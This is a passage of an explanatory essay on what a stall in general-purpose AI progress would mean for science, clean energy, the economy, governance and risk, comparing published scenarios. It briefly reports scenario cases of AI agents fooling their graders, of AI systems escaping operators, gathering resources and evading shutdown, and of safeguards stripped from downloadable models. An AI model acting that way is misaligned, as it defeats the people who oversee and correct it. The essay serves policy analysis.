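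Chemists who examined a sample of the predictions found little that was both new and useful. Researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, but Leeman and colleagues (2024) concluded that the laboratory had made none, mostly because the supposed discoveries were versions of known materials. A crystal's stability is easy to score, but somebody still has to find out whether the crystal would make a good battery and whether a factory could produce it by the tonne, which is much harder.

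Researchers get more from this kind of search when they start with a particular use. In 2024, Microsoft and an American national laboratory screened 32 million candidates for a battery material and narrowed them to 18 in about 80 hours. They then built a small working battery from one that uses up to 70 percent less lithium. The researchers chose the criteria, made the material and tested it themselves.

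### What holds clean energy back

Much of the technology for clean electricity already exists. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that 91 percent of the new renewable capacity completed in 2024 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. China installed about 277 gigawatts of solar panels that year, more than five times as much as the United States. The two countries used the same technology, and China uses only a little over twice as much electricity, so neither inventions nor electricity use explains most of the difference.

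Getting permission to connect to the grid is one obstacle to supplying clean energy. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 took about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008. Only 14 percent of the capacity for which developers requested connections between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023. Panels make up about a third of the cost of a large American solar farm, so even free panels would leave two-thirds of the cost and the same wait for a connection.

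Transmission lines take even longer. The developers of SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, began planning it in 2006 and didn't start building until 2023, although the cable technology they needed already existed.

Nuclear plants can take much longer and cost much more to build than planned, even when regulators have already certified the design. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia use a design first certified in 2006. The owners expected to pay about $14 billion and finish by 2017, but the reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion. A fusion plant would probably run into many of the same problems, although American regulators decided in 2023 to regulate fusion plants less strictly than ordinary nuclear reactors.

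AI can help with some of this. A language model can draft an environmental assessment, and grid operators are trying out AI to process applications faster. American environmental reviews used to take four and a half years on average, and part of that time was spent writing. But wildlife surveys have to cover the right seasons, courts have their own timetables, and neighbours may not want the power line. Amodei's essay discusses clean energy only briefly, but he agrees that technology isn't the only thing holding back progress on climate change. He cites nuclear power as a working technology that regulation and misplaced fears have held back.

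New inventions would still help a great deal with problems that solar panels and wind turbines don't solve, such as storing summer power for winter, flying long distances and making steel without coal. A much cheaper source of clean power would also win over some opponents. But a country that wants clean electricity by 2035 has little reason to wait for AGI.

### General models at work in science

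General-purpose models have begun to make their own discoveries. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes, though this is still uncertain. If it works in human cells, it would belong on Amodei's list of tools that drive biology forward, and it would be the strongest evidence yet for his view, because nobody built Claude to find gene editors.

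Most scientists use these models for more routine work. OpenAI estimates that about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced work in the life sciences, three-quarters of them to find, combine and compare published research. Its report also describes Sid Sijbrandij, whose rare bone cancer came back after he had run out of standard options. His team used ChatGPT to write code that combined scans, blood tests and genetic data, to read across many fields, and to prepare questions for specialists. No specialized tool could have done all of that. However, this is a single case, and OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, chose it.

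David Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, has said that general models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because they learn from human language. Marcus quotes this with approval. A specialized system is clearly better at predicting how a molecule binds, but a general model can run a system like AlphaFold and read the output, as a biologist does. Amodei expects general AI to help build more such tools.

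General models have done far better in mathematics than in medicine, and a lack of breadth doesn't explain the difference. A computer can check a proof faster than anyone can test a proposed cure for Alzheimer's.

### Which parts need breadth

The evidence suggests a rough division.

| Part of the problem | Need for breadth | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a molecule for a known target | Low | Data on safety and dose |
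| Reading scans | Low | Staff to act on the results |
| Choosing the target | High | Measurements of human biology |
| Running trials | Moderate | Patients and time |
| Controlling a plasma | Low | Time on real machines |
| Designing a whole fusion plant | High | Tests of materials, building experience |
| Permits and grid connections | Moderate | Consent, courts, equipment |

Choosing a drug target comes closest to needing general intelligence. A good choice may depend on a genetic study, an old failed trial, a result in mice that nobody could repeat, and a hunch about which of these to ignore. No one has a large set of right answers to train a narrow system on. It also requires learning over years from the results of one's own choices, the ability current models most clearly lack. Designing a fusion plant is similar in that a change to the magnets affects the walls, the cooling and the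 cost.

People already have this kind of breadth, though, and the tools described above were all built for them to use. Without AGI, biologists would still choose targets, with the help of predicted structures, a model trained on the literature, and perhaps a simulator of human cells. They would be slower and far fewer than Amodei's millions of geniuses, but both would have to wait for the same trials.

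General AI might not remove the need for people to do physical lab work, either. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the biotechnology company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biology research. Handling newborn mice takes dexterity that no machine has, so an AI that matched people only at mental work would need a person to do it.

The harm from a stall is therefore easier to see as years of delay than as cures lost forever. If cancer death rates keep falling by 2 percent a year, they will halve in about 34 years. If narrow tools doubled the rate of decline, they would halve in about 17 years. At Amodei's pace, death rates would fall by 87 percent in a decade, if he is right about the trials.

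## What a world with only narrow AI would look like

Medical progress would be slower in a world without general AI, but much else would depend on why general AI had failed to arrive. General-purpose models might stop improving while their abilities were still uneven, so that everyone had access to a model that was brilliant at mathematics but couldn't do an office job. They might instead turn out to be a poor product, with specialized tools such as AlphaFold doing most of the useful work. Or governments might decide that general AI was too dangerous and stop companies from building it.

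### Four scenarios of a stall

Three organizations have described in detail what could happen if general-purpose models stopped or nearly stopped improving. The OECD's scenario, by Hobbs and colleagues, is called "Progress Stalls". The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which helps British officials test their policies, includes two such scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a story called "Plateau". The OECD and the British office stress that their scenarios aren't predictions, and neither gives probabilities.

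| | "Progress Stalls" | "Slow Burn" | "Open Frontier" | "Plateau" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why progress flattens | Methods, inputs or funding hit limits soon after 2025 | Compute, data and current designs hit limits after 2028 | Conflict disrupts chip supplies after 2028 | Good data runs out and funding dries up in 2026 |
| Abilities | About those of 2025 | Better than experts at checkable work, weak at open-ended work | Same as "Slow Burn" | Good specialized agents, unreliable general ones |
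| Jobs | Not covered | Few losses, mostly junior | Large layoffs in technology, finance and professional services | AI mostly assists people |
| Growth | Not covered | Minimal gain | Modest gain | American downturn, then gradual gains |
| Investment | Could fall or stay high | Market correction in 2028 | Falling company values set off a correction in 2028 | AI shares crash in one ending and recover in the other |
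| Security | Not covered | Defenders mostly keep pace | Attackers outpace defenders | Defenses hold in one ending and fail in the other |
| Who gains | Not covered | Rich digital firms; China narrows the American lead | Firms using cheap open models; Chinese suppliers | Users of small, cheap models, or sellers of cyber defense |

"Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" make the most useful comparison because AI has the same abilities in both. By 2030 it writes nearly all code and handles well-defined tasks as well as a competent human assistant, but it is still bad at retaining skills it learns on the job. On the office's scale from 1 to 5, both scenarios score 1 for capability, but "Slow Burn" scores 1 for job losses and 4 for security, while "Open Frontier" scores 3 for job losses and 2 for security.

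Most of the difference comes from who controls the models. In "Slow Burn", firms worry about legal liability and seldom let AI act alone. In "Open Frontier", models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best. Any firm can therefore adapt one cheaply and give it wide access to the firm's systems, and any criminal can remove its safeguards. Even if a government knew exactly how capable AI would be when progress stalled, it would still know little about future unemployment or crime.

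Hobbs and colleagues describe only what AI can do, but they add two variants. "AI as a Narrow Tool" raises problem solving by one point on the OECD's five-point indicators, and "Simple AI Agents" raises metacognition by one point instead. The narrow tool gives an accountant better answers to hard tax questions. The simple agent doesn't improve those answers, but it can fill in the forms, detect that one is missing and request it.

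CFG's story depends on companies training agents by rewarding them for satisfying software that grades their work. Each field needs its own grader, and the agents learn to fool the graders instead of mastering the tasks. In 2027 an invented company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt, using five times as much compute as any earlier public model. In the ending called "A bright winter", the attempt brings only modest gains. In "Decentralised mayhem" it succeeds, a downloadable model matches the result four months later, and hackers soon remove that model's safeguards. The trouble in this second ending begins when progress restarts, so it isn't really about a plateau.

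### Ceilings that AI has already passed

Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025. To model a stall, they assumed that time horizons would level off at twice their length at the time. This gave ceilings of four hours for software, three hours for mathematics and a day for scientific questions, but only three minutes for using a computer and four for navigating websites. A model at those ceilings could write a program that takes a person four hours, but could fail at a web task, such as booking a train ticket, that takes a person more than four minutes.

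AI passed the software ceiling before the OECD published it in February 2026. METR had already listed Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of about five hours in December 2025. Faisal reports a horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is ten times the ceiling. The ceiling for mathematics is also out of date, because AI has now solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. It is less clear whether AI has passed the low ceilings for using computers and websites, because METR's main series consists mostly of software tasks. Those ceilings matter more to most office workers than the one for mathematics.

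The other scenarios are also partly out of date. In CFG's version of early 2026, leading models still answer that bowling balls float, which is true only of light ones. The scenario also has a shortage of data and money keeping companies from training larger models by the end of 2026, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster that year than before. The Government Office for Science's scenarios, published in June 2026, assume that AI will be substantially better by 2030 even in the slowest case. That case also has AI that cannot make breakthroughs on its own, but AI did so in mathematics three months later.

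Progress could still stall. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. A stall at that point would leave the world with much stronger models than "Progress Stalls" describes, so the scenarios are more useful for their mechanisms than for the level of ability they assume.

### Why the economy would keep changing

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology changes society more slowly than its invention suggests, because it must first spread. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect large effects. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, gives an example of the three stages in their account. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built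 on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. In slides of the same title, based on the same work, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

This argument doesn't require AI progress to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers that if they came to agree because GPT-5 was disappointing, they may not have understood the argument. But the argument is strongest if progress does stall. The main reply to it, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, is that sufficiently capable AI could get around the usual obstacles to adoption by learning on the job and solving its own deployment problems. Models that stalled because they couldn't learn on the job could not do this. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference,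 Narayanan makes an exception for a sudden break, such as AI that improves itself. A stall would rule that out too.

Recent evidence suggests that current models have a lot of unused potential. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, finds large effects in experiments but only modest ones in labor force surveys and official records. The likely reason, according to the review, is that firms need time to reorganize their work. Hobbs and colleagues cite a set of trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company in which programmers with AI assistants completed 26 percent more tasks. Sarma and colleagues say the lack of an effect on the whole economy could mean either that AI is spreading slowly or that it is at the start of a "productivity J-curve". On a J-curve, firms first spend time and money on retraining and new systems, which lowers measured productivity, and the benefits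 appear years later.

The models themselves are also a limit. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of employees, not even the two that score highest on its capability index. If models stopped improving at that level, firms would have to build software and procedures to work around their weaknesses.

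A stall would make that effort more worthwhile. A hospital choosing an AI system today has good reason to wait, because a better one will probably come out within months. A software company that spends two years working around a model's poor memory may find that the next model doesn't need the workaround. Both problems would disappear if everyone knew that models had stopped improving.

Prices would probably also keep falling. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 280-fold drop between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* quotes an OpenAI employee who put the drop at 99 percent in 18 months, which took solar power about 40 years. Both figures imply a roughly 20-fold fall each year. Some of the decline came from better algorithms, so prices would fall more slowly if researchers ran out of ideas. But developers could still train small models to imitate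 large ones, and better chips alone would cut the cost of computing about tenfold in nine years.

Suppose that stalled models could raise output per worker by 10 percent once every firm used them well, and that this took 20 years. Diffusion alone would then raise annual growth by about half a percentage point over that period. Respondents to the survey by Tetlock and co-authors expected roughly the same extra growth by 2030, although they also expected AI to keep advancing. It would therefore be hard to tell whether AI had stalled by looking only at economic growth.

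The Government Office for Science suggests that if obstacles to adoption persist, AI's economic effect could resemble that of information technology in the 1990s. It calls that effect "modest", but American productivity growth roughly doubled, to about 3 percent a year, for the decade after 1995.

Even the social effects of existing models are hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted had not happened by late 2025. In "Slow Burn", many young people come to depend on AI for friendship and romance, which requires no improvement in mathematics or software.

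### If the expected gains do not come

Investors have paid for abilities that AI doesn't yet have. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five American companies with the largest capital budgets would spend $736 billion in 2025 and 2026, much of it on data centers. If progress stalled, some of this spending would look foolish, though how much would depend on revenue.

Company values could fall sharply if investors came to expect slower growth, even if profits held up. Under a standard formula, a company is worth next year's profit divided by the gap between the return investors want and the profit growth they expect. If they want a 9 percent return and expect 6 percent growth, the company is worth 33 times that profit. If they cut their growth forecast to 3 percent, it is worth 17 times that profit, or about half as much.

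AI developers could save money if there were nothing left to discover. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, some $5 billion of it on research and training rather than serving customers. A company that stopped trying to build better models could cut most of that. But its competitors, including those that give their models away, would then catch up, and customers would have no reason to pay extra for the leader's product. In "Open Frontier", this is why the leading companies lose value in 2028. The benefits of AI go mostly to its users, much as cheap air travel has done more for passengers than for airlines' shareholders.

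Data centers would mostly keep running. Suppose one costs $10 billion, of which $6 billion goes on chips that will be worthless in five years and $4 billion on a building and power equipment that will then be worth $3 billion. The owners borrow $7 billion and put in $3 billion themselves. Running the data center costs $0.3 billion a year. The table shows the present value of five years of income plus the building, discounted at 7 percent a year.

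| Revenue per year | Value of the data center | Lenders, owed $7 billion | Owners, who put in $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion, as planned | $13.2 billion | Get everything back | Have $6.2 billion |
| $1.5 billion | $7.1 billion | Get everything back | Have almost nothing |
| $0.75 billion | $4.0 billion | Lose 43 percent | Have nothing |

In all three cases revenue exceeds running costs, so somebody will keep the machines on even if the original owners go bankrupt, and customers might barely notice. But at half the planned revenue, nobody would build another such data center, and orders for new chips would collapse.

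If AI stalled, how far the financial damage spread would depend on who had financed the construction. Large technology companies paid for the early construction mostly out of profits, so losses on it would fall mainly on their own shareholders. They have since relied more on debt. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that private lenders, which are less closely regulated than banks, would supply about $800 billion for data centers by 2028. In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl agreed on a $27 billion project in Louisiana, of which the funds own 80 percent. Meta rents the site and can leave after four years, in return for guaranteeing part of its value. A lender's losses on such a project would depend on how much the guarantee covered.

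The published scenarios are fairly optimistic about the effects of a bust. In "Slow Burn", credit and business investment shrink and many start-ups fail, but Britain avoids a recession. In CFG's "A bright winter", investors begin to return within about a year. According to CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, whose data end in early 2025, leading AI companies have inflated valuations but also substantial revenue, which is one reason for hope. The scenarios may still be too mild. When internet companies crashed in 2000, shareholders bore most of the losses, but losses on debt can spread from lender to lender, as they did in 2008.

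A bust could also come without a technical stall. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models how AI spreads through networks and argues that this spread can produce chaotic cycles of boom and bust. If that is right, a crash in AI shares would be poor evidence that the technology had reached its limit.

### Many specialized services

General-purpose models might also lose out to specialized ones. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a future built from specialized systems in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He called it "Comprehensive AI Services". His argument runs as follows:

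1. Developing AI consists of many separate tasks, such as gathering data, designing a network and testing the result.
2. Developers can automate each task with a system that has a limited job, a limited budget and a clear end.
3. With enough of these systems, people can quickly produce a new service for almost any other task.
4. The whole collection can therefore do anything that a single general AI could, without any one system that pursues broad goals of its own.

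To build a bridge this way, an engineer might ask one service for designs, another to calculate how each would behave in high winds, and a third to estimate the cost. The engineer would then choose a design. None of the services would need the goal of getting the bridge built, or any information about the country's other bridges.

Drexler wasn't predicting that AI would fall short of generality. If the collection could produce a good service for any new task on demand, it would meet the definitions of AGI based on work, even though no single part was general. In a world with only narrow AI, the third step mostly fails. Each new tool would need its own experts and data, so there would be excellent tools for predicting protein structures and reading mammograms, but poor ones for jobs that leave no useful records.

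People would have plenty to do in such a world. Somebody would have to notice, for example, that the cheapest bridge design requires a kind of steel the builder can't get, and the three services might all lack that information. A program could take over this coordination only if it understood the client, the builder and the limits of every tool, which takes a great deal of generality. So a combination of narrow tools is general only if something in it can handle the work that none of the tools covers.

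Since Drexler's report came out, a year before GPT-3, the field has partly moved away from his proposal. Developers used to build separate systems for translation, summarizing and answering questions, but one large model now does all of these better, and training on many kinds of text helps with each task. Current practice still looks quite like his proposal in that companies run many copies of a model, give each a small assignment with a budget, and let them call on specialized tools. Experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed thought it plausible that strong general systems would exist alongside specialized systems that do better at their particular tasks.

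Competition is another reason to doubt that a world of pure tools would last. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) argues that a system that acts will tend to beat one that only advises. If a job has a hundred steps and a person takes ten minutes to approve each one, approvals alone add almost 17 hours. A competitor that lets its AI act without approval will usually finish first. An agent can also choose its own experiments and learn from the results, while a tool learns only from the data people give it. Customers might accept the delay in medicine or aviation, where mistakes can do serious harm, but they are less likely to accept it in advertising or software.

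### Choosing not to build general AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent general AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold is highly capable but narrow, and it doesn't act on its own. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. Aguirre would let companies build systems with one or two of these properties, under rules that become stricter as the systems become more powerful, but would bar them from building systems with all three.

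His "tool AI" is therefore not always narrow. A system that answered every question as well as an expert, but never acted, could be allowed under his scheme and still count as AGI if AGI is defined only by mental abilities. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed a similar system, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals. One objection is that simple scaffolding could turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action that would best serve some goal and then carrying that action out. Safety would then depend on controlling who could run the system and what they connected it to.

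To enforce the ban, Aguirre proposes limiting companies to 10^27 computing operations to train a model and 10^20 a second to run one. Governments could check compliance with these limits more easily than with rules on software, because only a few companies can make advanced chips and large data centers are hard to hide. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be legally liable for any harm those systems caused.

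The limit on training would have an immediate effect. It is about 50 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since GPT-4's release, they passed the limit in the second half of 2025.

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit on training compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that took 10^27 operations to train in 2025 will take about 5.5 × 10^24 in 2030. Training it in 100 days would require nearly 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2025 but only about 1,600 in 2030, assuming the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed. Inspectors could easily find a data center with 300,000 chips, but thousands of organizations might own 1,600. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research on algorithms, which would be much harder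 to police. The limit would still stop the largest models from growing and delay more capable ones by several years.

Competition between countries is the other difficulty. Each might fear that a rival would break the agreement and gain a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. By contrast, no scientist has credibly reported cloning a human, although cloning has been possible in other mammals since 1996. But human cloning offers no military or commercial advantage, whereas companies expect general AI to offer both. An agreement on AI would need strong inspections and a widespread belief that winning the race would be dangerous for the winner too.

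### Dangers that would remain

A lasting stall would remove the dangers that most worry advocates of a halt. There would be no intelligence explosion, and so no system so far ahead of people that nobody could understand or stop it. People would also remain better than AI at at least some kinds of work, so AI could not make human labor unnecessary.

Loss of control would be less likely but might still be possible. In "Open Frontier", some AI systems escape their operators, gather resources and evade shutdown, although they are no more capable than those in "Slow Burn". The Government Office for Science includes AI systems outside human control among the risks that could cause significant harm even if AI doesn't improve dramatically. A system that can't learn a new job would be bad at long-term strategy, so people would have a good chance of containing it. Containing thousands of copies at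 once could still be expensive.

Cyberattack is the clearest remaining danger, since current models are already good at finding weaknesses in software. A stall might help defenders, because companies could run the best available model over their own code and repair what it found, and no stronger model would arrive six months later and find more. That would work for software that someone maintains, but many hospitals, water companies and small firms rely on old equipment that nobody will ever repair. The story "Decentralised mayhem" depicts the result, with attacking programs that lack deep insight but are numerous enough to overwhelm shops, delivery networks and local governments.

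Misuse of biology is more worrying because human bodies can't be patched like software. Developers can refuse dangerous requests to models that run on their own computers. But if models stopped improving, cheap copies of the best ones would eventually run on ordinary machines, where no company could monitor them. The danger could therefore grow for years even if the models' abilities didn't. CFG's "A bright winter" avoids a biological attack partly by assuming that specialized biological models still can't simulate specific viral mutations. A stall in general-purpose models wouldn't guarantee that, because biologists could keep improving specialized ones. Tighter checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which that story also assumes, would help regardless of what AI could do.

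Mass surveillance needs no further progress in AI. In a 2007 study, American and Mexican students spoke about 16,000 words a day on average, or about 21,000 tokens. In 2025, several companies charged ten cents per million tokens of text read by a small model. At that price, reading everything said by 50 million people would cost about $40 million a year, not counting the cost of recording and transcribing it. East Germany's secret police needed around 90,000 full-time employees to watch 16 million people and still missed most of what they said.

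A stall would probably spread some kinds of power and concentrate others. Once free models matched their products, the leading developers would lose much of their influence, but the owners of chips, data and well-known products would keep theirs. The Government Office for Science expects control of high-quality data to become a major source of power in "Slow Burn". In "Open Frontier", countries depend less on a few American companies, but Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe, and China uses other countries' dependence on them as leverage.

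### When progress resumes

A plateau could end gradually or suddenly, depending on what caused it. If compute had become too expensive, progress would return gradually as chips improved, and governments could see it coming. If researchers had been missing an idea, progress could return suddenly once they found it, because companies would already own enough chips to apply it on a large scale. In "Slow Burn", the Government Office for Science warns that slower progress could make institutions more likely to be "surprised" by a later breakthrough. A deliberate halt could also end suddenly if one government withdrew and others rushed to follow.

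The years in between would be useful. Safety researchers now have a few months to study a model before a new one replaces it, and during a plateau they could study the same model for years. Schools could work out what to teach, courts could settle who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake, and doctors could learn when to distrust an AI diagnosis.

But the loss of interest that caused or followed a stall could leave much of this work undone. Both British scenarios assume that cuts in investment hold back safety research. In "Decentralised mayhem", policymakers treat FrontierAI's breakthrough as an isolated success. A downloadable model rivals it just four months later, and laws against publishing such models come after people have copied it worldwide.
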